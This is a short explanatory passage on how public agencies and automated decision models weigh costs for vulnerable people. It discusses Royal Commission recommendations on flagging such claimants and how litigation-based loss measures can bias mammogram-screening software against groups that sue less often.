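The agency can use different costs for vulnerable people only if it knows who they are. The Royal Commission recommended marking the records of people whose circumstances make it hard to respond to a compliance check, and removing the marker only once the person or other evidence confirms that the problem has ended. It also wanted the agency to work out in advance which vulnerable groups each new programme would affect. However, these records contain sensitive information, some people will hide their difficulties and others may exaggerate them, and two claimants with identical evidence may receive different decisions. An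 agency could limit this last problem by using vulnerability only to decide who gets a human review, then applying the same standard of proof to everyone.

Measuring losses in money or lawsuits can also hide inequality. Losing 300 euros may mean a cancelled holiday for one person and a month without enough food for another. If one group of patients sues half as often as another after a missed cancer, a model that bases the cost of a missed cancer on litigation will set that cost half as high for them. Software using the model will then clear their mammograms at a higher risk of cancer, although a missed cancer harms them just as much.
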